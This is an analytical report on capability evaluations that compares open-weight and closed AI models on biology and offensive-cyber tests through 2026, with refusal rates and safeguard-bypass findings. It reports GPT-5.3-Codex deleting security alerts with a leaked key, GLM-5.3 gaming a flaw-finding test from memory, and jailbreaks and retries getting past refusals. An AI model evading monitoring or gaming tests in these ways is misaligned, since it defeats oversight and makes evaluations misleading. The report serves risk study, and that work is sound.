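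The same treatment did much less in cybersecurity. The researchers trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, but it improved only slightly on professional-level ones, within the margin of error. No version beat o3 on the cyber tests. In simulated networks, which test whether a model can carry out an attack from start to finish, every model scored 0% unless it received hints. Most failures came from weaknesses as an agent, such as managing time badly or giving up early, rather than from a lack of hacking knowledge.

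OpenAI released the weights in early August, partly because of the study's results. Even the fine-tuned model mostly performed below o3, which OpenAI had rated below High, and added little to what other open-weight models could already do.

OpenAI did not fine-tune the other open-weight models, so the study understates their worst-case capabilities and exaggerates gpt-oss's lead over them. It also did not give o3 the extra biology training. The comparison with o3 is still a fair measure of the threat, because an attacker can retrain gpt-oss but not o3. However, it understates the gap between the underlying models.

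### What a few percentage points can show

The difference of 3 to 5 points between the fine-tuned gpt-oss and R1-0528 looks small. Some of it could be chance. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, and we treat the questions as a sample of all the questions that someone could have asked, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions, so a score of 45% has a margin of error of about 5 points. Its World-Class Biology test has only 96 questions, so the same score has a margin of about 10 points. Comparing two models on the same questions is somewhat more precise, because both tend to fail the hard ones. Averaging four tests also helps. Published margins can be much narrower. OpenAI says in the ChatGPT Agent card that its intervals reflect variation between repeated attempts at the same problems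 and leave out some of the variation between problems.

*AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that o3 scored 43.8% on the virology test in April 2025, against 22.1% for expert virologists with internet access. A year later the best closed model scored 52.0%, a gain of about 8 points. At that pace, the gap of 3 to 5 points between open and closed models, if real, corresponds to four to seven months of progress. This conversion is crude, since the gap is an average over four tests and the pace comes from one of them, but it makes a lag of years hard to believe.

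Such a gap can't show that one model is over a capability threshold and the other is under it. Nobody knows what score a model needs for a novice to succeed with its help, and the chance of success may not rise smoothly with the score. If a procedure has 20 steps that must all go right, advice that is right 95% of the time at each step gets someone through 36% of the time, while advice that is right 90% of the time gets them through only 12%. In this case, a five-point difference roughly triples the chance of success. If the real obstacle is manual skill or access to a laboratory, the same five points make no difference.

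A proxy task can support an inability argument only if the model scores low on it. By mid-2025, R1-0528, Kimi K2, Qwen3 Thinking and gpt-oss no longer scored low. Their developers could still say that nobody had shown the models to be dangerous, but that is a weaker claim than saying the models lack the ability.

Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of open releases could gradually push open models to High or beyond without any one of them being a clear step change. They thought that even small open-source models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

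### GLM-5.2 and the tests of 2026

In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It scored 52.0% on the virology test, the highest of any model SecureBio had tested, and beat every human expert who had taken the test. A year earlier, o3 had beaten 94% of them. GPT-5.5 also outscored the experts on SecureBio's other written tests, with 56.2% in molecular biology, 64.7% on dangerous human pathogens and 53.2% on World-Class Biology.

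Refusals now distort many of these comparisons. Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the pathogen questions and more than half of the molecular biology ones. It scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the questions it did answer, but those may have been easier. An open-weight model that refuses nothing is scored on the whole test, so leaving out the questions a closed model refused can overstate the closed model's relative ability. Counting refusals as wrong answers can understate it, because a model may refuse questions it could answer.

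GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June 2026, arguably came closest of any open-weight model to catching up with closed models. SaferAI, a safety non-profit, tested it on offensive cyber tasks and on dual-use biology, which has both legitimate and harmful applications. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which draws on TechCrunch's reporting, SaferAI put it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it.

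The estimate of "a few months" covers cyber and biology together, and the press account gives no separate biology score, so it is weaker evidence than the gpt-oss study about how far GLM-5.2 lags in biology alone. The refusal result is clearer, and CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, also found that GLM-5.2 blocks fewer sensitive biology questions than American models. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2 overall.

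Closed models can also be jailbroken. According to The Next Web, the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models' developers can patch these vulnerabilities.

Open-weight developers have published much less about biology than the companies with closed models. Ho and Berg examined eight companies in June 2025 and found that four, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, had not disclosed whether they had tested for biological risk. The Next Web reports that Z.AI published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, although Z.AI co-authored the open-weight risk framework by Tse and colleagues. Outsiders have therefore had to do much of the testing. SecureBio now publishes all its scores on a dashboard covering nine companies and more than three years of models, which makes it easier to compare models whose developers use different private tests.

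### Have open models matched the triggers?

The answer depends on which trigger, and for two of the three the evidence is indirect.

| Triggering model | Date | Developer's finding | Open-weight match | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | Threshold not ruled out | Probable with GLM-5.2 | At most about 13 months |
| ChatGPT Agent | 17 July 2025 | Threshold not ruled out | Approximate on written tests with fine-tuned gpt-oss; probable on research tasks with GLM-5.2 | About 3 weeks on written tests; at most about 11 months on research tasks |
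| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 August 2025 | Alert reached, critical level undecided | Probable with GLM-5.2 | At most about 11 months |

ChatGPT Agent is the easiest case. SecureBio found that it performed at roughly the level of o3 on tasks that don't require gathering many sources. The fine-tuned gpt-oss also performed at about o3's level on SecureBio's written tests, so an open-weight model was close to the triggering model about three weeks after the trigger. Both comparisons are approximate, though, and could hide differences of a few points. OpenAI also acted partly because of the agent's skill at web research, where it was clearly ahead of o3. The short lag is weak evidence of how quickly rivals catch up, because OpenAI built both models. Measured from o3's release in April, the lag is a little under four months.

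The most important results for Claude Opus 4 came from a private trial with a private rubric, which Anthropic ran only on Claude models. Ho and Berg observe that outsiders rarely know how one company's model would do on another company's test. Even Sonnet 3.7, which needed no ASL-3 safeguards, had beaten the experts on the public virology test, so an open-weight model could match that score and still be well short of Opus 4.

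The case for GLM-5.2 rests on a comparison with GPT-5.5, which SecureBio placed above every Anthropic model on the virology and World-Class Biology tests. A model a few months behind GPT-5.5 is roughly level with the closed models of the winter of 2025–26, which were at least six months newer than Opus 4 and four months newer than Deep Think. It would be surprising if GLM-5.2 were worse at biology than either, but it could be if its strengths are uneven, as R1's were. The dates are upper bounds because an earlier open-weight model may have matched these closed models sooner. Deep Think is the least certain of the three because Google DeepMind withheld the details of its threat models.

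The three companies added safeguards because of a doubt that also applies to GLM-5.2, even if the model would not score exactly 63% in Anthropic's trial.

### Written tests and laboratory work

Models help novices a lot in written tests related to making biological weapons. Anthropic's trial is one example. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a 2026 study by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, used a larger set of written and computer-based biology tasks and found that novices with access to language models were about four times as accurate as those without.

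The effect has been hard to find in the laboratory. Also in 2026, Hong and colleagues published *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted harmless laboratory tasks with or without language models. They estimated that the models improved success by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a reduction in success and more than a doubling. Neither this trial nor the developers' tests described here demonstrated that a novice with a model can complete the work a weapon would require.

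Sceptics take this as support for a long-standing objection. Much laboratory skill is tacit, learned by doing and hard to put into words, and a multiple-choice test can't measure it even if the questions are about practical problems. Virus work also requires well-equipped laboratories, which are expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. The non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* still described the gap between what AI can compute and what happens physically in a laboratory as a significant constraint. If the main barrier is in the laboratory, models could go from 20% to 100% on every written test without making an attack much more likely.

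Ho and Berg accept much of this but think it can be overstated. Expert virologists don't seem to rank manual skill far above the other obstacles, some tacit knowledge is not manual, and many people already have access to a laboratory. They conclude that the tests are not strong evidence that models can enable amateurs to build bioweapons, but that Anthropic was still largely justified in adding its safeguards because the tests couldn't rule this out.

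The sceptics' objection offers the developer of an open-weight model with similar scores a different defence, which is that the model may provide enough knowledge, but its users lack the practical skills and equipment. This is a claim about people and laboratories, so proxy tasks given to the model cannot test it. Trials like the one by Hong and colleagues can test it, but they are slow. That trial measured the models of mid-2025, the generation that set off the triggers, and by the summer of 2026 anyone could download a newer and probably stronger model.

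## February to July 2026: open models approach the closed cyber frontier

Tests of cyber capabilities can be more realistic than tests of biological ones. Cyberattacks take place on computers, so evaluators can build a small network, put a model inside it and see how far it gets. They don't have to guess, as they do in biology, whether a novice could follow the model's advice in a laboratory. Between February and April 2026, tests like these led OpenAI to add new safeguards to one model and Anthropic to withhold another from the public. By the end of July, open-weight models had roughly caught up with the OpenAI model but were still well short of Anthropic's.

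### OpenAI's first cyber trigger

In November 2025, OpenAI rated its coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High in cybersecurity, but expected models to cross that threshold "in the near future". OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* also rates the next model, GPT-5.2-Codex, below High.

GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as having High cyber capability. A model meets this threshold if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that past incidents of severe harm had all required three skills: finding advanced exploits, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first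 model to pass OpenAI's tests for all three.

GPT-5.3-Codex improved on GPT-5.2-Codex mostly in completing attacks from start to finish. It did no better on professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, and on CVE-Bench, a set of web applications with known flaws, it scored 90%, up from 87%. But it completed 12 of OpenAI's 15 simulated network attacks, up from 8. In one scenario, it set off too many alerts to finish, then found a key in a log file and used it to get into the alert system and delete the alerts. OpenAI had left the key exposed by mistake, and the model failed the scenario after OpenAI fixed this.

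OpenAI considers success on these tests necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. The simulated networks are not hardened targets, and one success in 16 attempts counts as a pass. The security firm Irregular tested the model on a separate set of multi-stage attacks, and the model solved none of them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that the model "hits 'high'" (Fortune, 2026), but in the system card OpenAI says only that it cannot rule this out. The High rating was therefore precautionary, like the ones in biology.

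The new safeguards included monitoring conversations, tracking suspicious accounts and requiring some heavy users of risky functions to verify their identity. OpenAI expected powerful cyber capabilities to spread quickly beyond its own models, and it thought helping defenders would matter most in the medium term.

### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Through *Project Glasswing* (2026), it gave Apple, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and other partners access to find and fix flaws in important software. It also extended access to over 40 more organisations and committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

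*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes Mythos Preview's ability to develop exploits as one of Anthropic's primary motivations for restricting the model. An exploit is code that uses a flaw in software to do something the software should prevent. Many flaws are hard to exploit. An attacker may first have to use the flaw to gain limited abilities, such as reading or overwriting memory, and then combine these to take control of the program. Mythos Preview could do both steps.

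*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned flaws it had found in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits in the same experiment. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to look for serious flaws overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning. Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model to do this. The ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which other developers are also pursuing.

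ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, measures the same ability more systematically. It gives a model 41 flaws, all since fixed, in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. For each flaw, the model tries to demonstrate 16 increasingly advanced capabilities, from reaching the flaw and causing a crash up to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code inside the program. Cheng and colleagues found that Mythos Preview achieved arbitrary code execution on 21 of the 41 flaws. None of the other models they compared achieved it on any flaw with the standard setup.

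Some critics thought Anthropic was exaggerating Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly measure exploit development, and put the model about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released later in April, was about three months ahead. There was weaker evidence that Mythos Preview was a similar advance in finding flaws. Glasswing partners reported many more vulnerabilities after they got access, but they were also spending much more on the search. In the heavily audited code library curl, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and reported four that weren't real. The start-up AISLE claimed that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. The case for withholding Mythos Preview therefore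 rests mainly on its ability to develop exploits.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, tested Mythos Preview independently. Its main test was "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from initial reconnaissance to complete takeover. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that an early version of the model was the first to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

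OpenAI soon released GPT-5.5, a closed model with some of these abilities, to the public with safeguards. Access to closed models can also end quickly. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the US government required Anthropic in June 2026 to get licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone, which nobody could do with an open-weight model.

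### How AISI measured the lag

In July 2026, AISI published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first analysis of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cybersecurity. The analysis covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, each a candidate for the most cyber-capable open-weight model when it was released.

The first part of the study uses 70 narrow tasks in areas such as web exploitation, reverse engineering and cryptography. AISI sorts them by the kind of person who could typically solve them:

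| Level | Typical person | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Has a technical background but little cybersecurity experience | 18 |
| Apprentice | About 1–3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 |

AISI gave each model five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) per attempt, and compared average success rates. This token limit is fairly low for recent models, but the open models matched the same closed models when AISI raised it to 50 million and used the full suite of 96 tasks.

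The second part tests whether a model can keep an attack going. "The Last Ones" is a network of about 20 machines in four subnets, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours to complete the attack. The model starts with access to the network. AISI ran each model ten times, with up to 100 million tokens per run, and measured the average number of steps it completed.

| Open-weight model | Test | Comparable closed model | Lag |
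|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Narrow tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Narrow tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | None; it fell below Sonnet 4.5 | At least 7 months |

AISI's headline estimate is that open-weight models lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months. Its earlier internal tests, which covered open-weight models released between January and September 2025, found a lag of 6 to 10 months. The new estimate fits GLM-5.2 well but understates V4-Pro's lag. V4-Pro did worse on the simulated network than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been at the frontier.

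GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.3-Codex on isolated hacking skills at all four difficulty levels, although the expert level has only eight tasks, too few to reliably detect a moderate difference. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to trigger OpenAI's cyber safeguards, on 5 February. GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June, so an open-weight model reached the same level on these skills in a little over four months. But GPT-5.3-Codex had passed OpenAI's tests largely because it was better at whole attacks, and GLM-5.2 was weaker at those.

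On "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell from the results whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or was unable to keep planning over such a long task. The difference matters because better scaffolding, or a person stepping in at the difficult point, could fix a planning problem. AISI has few of these simulated networks, which it calls ranges, so it treats them as weaker evidence than the 70 tasks. Its other ranges gave broadly similar results.

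AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not look for prompts or other optimisations suited to them. It also did not train them further. Such training had helped gpt-oss only slightly in cybersecurity, but it might help more with a model that can already complete much of an attack.

The ranges also make attacks easier than in a well-run company, because nobody defends the network and models aren't penalised for setting off alerts. Woodward and Rogoyski cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which found that attacks by AI models tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. A model that finishes the range might therefore get caught early in a real attack, though this is less reassuring for organisations that don't monitor their networks. In 2025, a state-sponsored group got Anthropic's coding agent to do an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work in a campaign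 against about thirty organisations, and a few of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic detected that campaign because the attackers were using its service.

Safeguards barely interfered with AISI's tests. V4-Pro sometimes refused narrow tasks, usually in reverse engineering, but AISI got past these refusals by retrying a few times.

The open models were also much cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on "The Last Ones" cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in each pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro, or about 45 times as much. Low prices help an attacker most when a model succeeds occasionally, and much less when it gets stuck at the same step every time.

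### CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, reached a similar estimate by a different method. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compares the model's cyber capabilities to those of Opus 4.6, a lag of about four months. In overall capability, the model matched GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025, a lag of about six months. Epoch AI's figures from later in the year instead show a longer lag in cybersecurity than in general capability, so which lag is longer seems to depend on the model and the tests.

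CAISI combines results from many benchmarks using item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams. It gives each model *i* an ability θ_i and each task *j* a difficulty δ_j, and estimates both from the pattern of successes and failures. The probability that the model succeeds is

p_ij = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − δ_j)).

On CAISI's scale, an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model has a 50% chance of completing a task, a model rated 400 points higher has about a 91% chance. The method can compare models that took different tests, but it assumes that the same tasks are hard for all models. An open-weight model that is good at puzzles and poor at exploits could get the same rating as a closed model with the opposite strengths.

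The individual scores show how far GLM-5.2 was from newer closed models:

| Model | ExploitBench | Difficult capture-the-flag challenges |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21% | 39% |
| Opus 4.8 | 38% | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 71% |
| Mythos Preview | 57% | 66% |

CAISI turned off the outer safeguards on the three closed models for these tests, so the scores measure what the models can do rather than what an ordinary user could get from them. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers from downloaded weights.

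GLM-5.2 has some safety training. It refused most of 30 requests with a clearly malicious purpose, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks also often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten ExploitBench tasks. A request to build an exploit looks much the same whether it comes from an attacker or a security researcher, and an attacker has no reason to state a malicious purpose. CAISI did not test versions with the refusals removed, so its findings are a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

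### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the model together before that date. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* puts its cyber capabilities above GLM-5.2's but significantly below those of the best closed models. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence.

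| Model | Average steps on The Last Ones | Complete attacks | Arbitrary code execution on ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 of 32 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 41 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 of 32 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 41 |
| Most capable US closed models | 28.5 of 32 | 6 or 7 of 10 for the best two | 20 of 41 on average |

K3 averaged 17 steps, slightly more than Opus 4.6's 16. Opus 4.6 had been the best model on this test before Mythos Preview, ahead of GPT-5.3-Codex. By the end of July, less than six months after OpenAI's first cyber trigger, an open-weight model had probably matched the triggering model on a long simulated attack, which GLM-5.2 had not done, as well as on isolated skills. OpenAI used its own simulated networks when it made the trigger decision, and nobody has published K3's results on those.

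The lag is shorter if measured by the first complete attack. Mythos Preview completed one in April, and K3 did so a little over three months later. K3 succeeded in only one of ten attempts, so its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If the rate is 10%, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Failed attempts on a real network might alert its defenders, but an attacker could spread the attempts over ten networks.

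On ExploitBench, K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. The leading US models averaged 76%, according to figures that The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* took from the institutes' charts. K3's overall cyber rating has a wider 95% confidence interval than those of the other models because it rests only on these 41 tasks. The spread of the scores gives a rough idea of the uncertainty. If K3's results on individual flaws had a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error on its average would be

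1.96 × 20 / √41 ≈ 6 points.

This makes the eight-point lead over GLM-5.2 fairly uncertain, especially since CAISI had measured GLM-5.2 at 21% earlier the same month. The 44-point gap to the leading closed models is far too large to be chance. K3's failure to achieve code execution was not bad luck either. If it could do this for even 10% of such flaws, it would have had only about a 1% chance of failing on all 41.

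Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* is somewhat more favourable. Irregular tested a version of K3 that it hosted itself and found it strong on limited technical tasks, including some in browser exploitation and memory corruption. K3 was particularly good at turning partial access into complete attack chains. The two results are compatible, because a model could do well on such tasks and still fail against a fully protected V8 engine.

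A White House science adviser accused Moonshot of training K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Claude. The Decoder suggests this could explain why K3's exploits lag behind its general ability. Anthropic's filters block advanced offensive requests, so Claude's answers would contain few examples of high-level exploitation. If this is right, the safeguards on closed models may also slow down developers who copy them. The accusation and the explanation are both unproven, and K3 may simply have had less general ability than its benchmark scores implied.

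### The level nobody had matched

AISI warns that its figure of 4 to 7 months does not predict when open models will reproduce the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. GLM-5.2 had caught up with closed models from before the jump. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and the April models were well above that trend. A sudden advance by closed models lengthens the lag if open developers improve at a steady pace, but it may not if they can quickly copy whatever caused the advance.

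Adding 4 to 7 months to the announcement date of Mythos Preview gives a date between August and November 2026. In late May, Cheng and colleagues expected models at Mythos Preview's level to become widely available somewhat later, within 6 to 12 months, or between November 2026 and May 2027. Their forecast covers closed models that the public can use as well as open-weight models.

AISI's narrow tasks would be a poor way to check either date, including for Z.AI's next model, GLM-5.3. Mythos Preview had already solved the six longest tasks on every attempt, even with the low token limit. An open-weight model could match that result and still be unable to turn a browser flaw into a working exploit, the ability that led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview.

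## August to November 2026: GLM-5.3 and the capability for which Mythos Preview was withheld

Within weeks of Kimi K3's release, an open-weight model had gained much of the ability for which Mythos Preview was withheld. On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, and said it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. By the end of October, four outside organisations had published tests of the model, and a fifth had used it to break into six releases of Firefox. No earlier open-weight model had come so close to a capability for which a developer had withheld a model from the public.

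### A two-week delay

Z.ai said it would publish the weights about two weeks after the announcement, once it had finished its security assessments and strengthened the safeguards. In the meantime, a small group of launch partners had early access, and Z.ai planned to offer the most sensitive cyber functions only to verified users. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, quoted by Baptista and Chen for Reuters, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying an open release.

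The safeguards included systems that screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to refuse malicious tasks. Only the refusal training stays with the model when someone downloads it. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used GLM-5.3 after the release, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Z.ai released the weights around the end of August.

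GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every gain to post-training, the stage in which a developer trains a finished base model to carry out tasks. As Z.ai scaled up post-training, cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". Z.ai had deliberately let the model practise finding vulnerabilities. But according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, the company was surprised by how much better the model became at exploiting them.

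GLM-5.3's score is a problem for anyone who had relied on tests of GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June, and more training on the same base raised the score on ExploitBench, which uses flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, from 24% to 54%. A group with Z.ai's skills and resources could probably have got a similar result from the downloaded weights. When OpenAI gave gpt-oss extra cyber training in 2025, the model hardly improved, so the result of such an experiment on one open-weight model may not hold for the next. Few attackers could repeat Z.ai's training, though, because it used so many simulated workspaces that the developers could not build them all and had AI agents build some.

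### Z.ai's own scores

Z.ai compared GLM-5.3 with other models on three cyber tests:

| Test | What it measures | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Finding known flaws in source code and confirming them | 84.5% | 77.2% | 80.0% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | Progress towards exploiting flaws in V8 | 54.4% | 24.4% | 32.2% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
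| ExploitGym, 2 hours | Exploits completed, out of 869 tasks | 105 | 29 | 36 | 181 | 216 |
| ExploitGym, 6 hours | The same, with more time | 130 | 39 | 70 | 247 | 293 |

In June 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, to vetted organisations. It is a version of the public model Claude Fable 5 without the cyber safeguards. The model card lists the scores in that column under Fable 5, while Reuters and The Batch attribute them to Mythos 5.

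The claim that GLM-5.3 had nearly caught up with Mythos 5 rests on CyberGym, which is a poor test for comparing them. With 1,507 tasks, the margin of error on a score of 84.5% is about two points, so the three leading models in the table are effectively tied. Even GLM-5.2 was only about seven points behind them. On the two tests of exploitation, which matter more here, GLM-5.3 was well ahead of the other open-weight models but far behind Mythos 5.

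GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 both scored 60 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general benchmark, but GLM-5.3 scored 22 points higher on ExploitBench. Someone who followed only the general index would have concluded that little had changed since July.

### A first test that found almost nothing

Japan's AI Safety Institute, which is separate from the British AISI, ran its own test of GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench. The model at first averaged 0.61 points out of 16, compared with 2.80 for the older GLM-5.2, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

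The logs explained why. On 32 of the 41 tasks, GLM-5.3 had never called the grading tool, so any exploit it had written earned no points. The institute changed three settings in the test software, which controlled whether the model's reasoning mode was on and whether the model could see its own earlier reasoning. It then tested both GLM models again:

| Model | Average score | Share of maximum | Flaws on which it reached the top stage |
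|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 8.34 of 16 | 52% | 8 of 41 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.22 of 16 | 33% | 1 of 41 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.37 of 16 | 21% | 0 of 41 |

The top stage is arbitrary code execution, in which the attacker controls what the program does next. GLM-5.3 achieved this on seven of its eight flaws, while Kimi K3 had not managed it on any flaw in July. Each model had one attempt per flaw, and GLM-5.3's attempts cost about $17 each at list prices.

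The first run had understated GLM-5.3's score by a factor of almost 14. The institute discovered this because it had expected the newer model to do better and investigated the low score. If GLM-5.3 had been the first model of its kind, a score of 4% might have seemed plausible and could have been used as evidence for an inability argument. The institute points out that failure under one set of conditions doesn't show that an open-weight model lacks an ability, since attackers can choose their own tools and settings.

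Official assessments can also be out of date when they appear. On 2 October, the same institute reported, based on tests of GLM-5.2, that the ability to write advanced exploits had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. By then, GLM-5.3's weights had been public for about a month.

### GLM-5.3 against Mythos Preview

The Japanese results allow a rough comparison with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld in April. In July, CAISI had measured Mythos Preview at 57% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 at 21%, the same score that the Japanese institute gave GLM-5.2. If the two setups are similar, GLM-5.3's 52% in the Japanese tests puts it slightly below Mythos Preview and above GPT-5.5, which had scored 41%. CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September and gave it about 9.8 points, or 61%, but this score used the best of three attempts at each flaw, so it isn't directly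 comparable.

The averages may make the two models look more alike than they are. Anthropic had reported in May that Mythos Preview achieved arbitrary code execution on 21 of the 41 flaws. That was three times as many as GLM-5.3 did in the Japanese test, although the setups differed.

Anthropic compared the two models directly. On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, wrote that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, has strong capabilities for building complete exploits without human help. It produced a working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, or 12%, compared with 56, or 14%, for Mythos Preview, according to Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, an article on the blog of the hosting company Donweb. If the attempts are independent and each model made 410, the margin of error on the difference is about

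1.96 × √(2 × 0.129 × 0.871 / 410) ≈ 4.6 points,

where 0.129 is the average success rate of the two models. The observed difference was 1.5 points, so this test can't tell the models apart. It also can't rule out that GLM-5.3's true success rate is only a little over half of Mythos Preview's.

In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple attacks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it benefits if customers and governments see open-weight models as dangerous. But it gains less from reporting that a free model nearly equals one it had considered too dangerous to release, and the Japanese and American government tests support its account of GLM-5.3's capabilities. The security firm Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks in the firm's tests.

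### Whole attacks

Irregular's tests came closer to a full intrusion. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes 13 scenarios based on real incidents. In each, a model must choose a route through a simulated network, carry out steps that depend on one another, and recover when something fails. GLM-5.3 completed three of the 13 at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

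OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, according to *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne. The scenarios weren't identical, but the difference is large. GLM-5.2 had also been weaker at long attacks than at individual hacking skills.

Irregular also found a problem that affects several of the other scores. It planted vulnerabilities in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs that the researchers examined, the model had reconstructed the original code from memory, which helped it see what had changed. This didn't break the test's rules, but it means a good score doesn't necessarily show skill at finding flaws in unfamiliar code. ExploitBench has a similar weakness because it uses known flaws, and models may have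 seen the fixes, or even the exploits, in training. Closed models also draw on memory, so this probably distorts the absolute scores more than the comparison between open and closed models.

### Near Mythos, or half a year behind?

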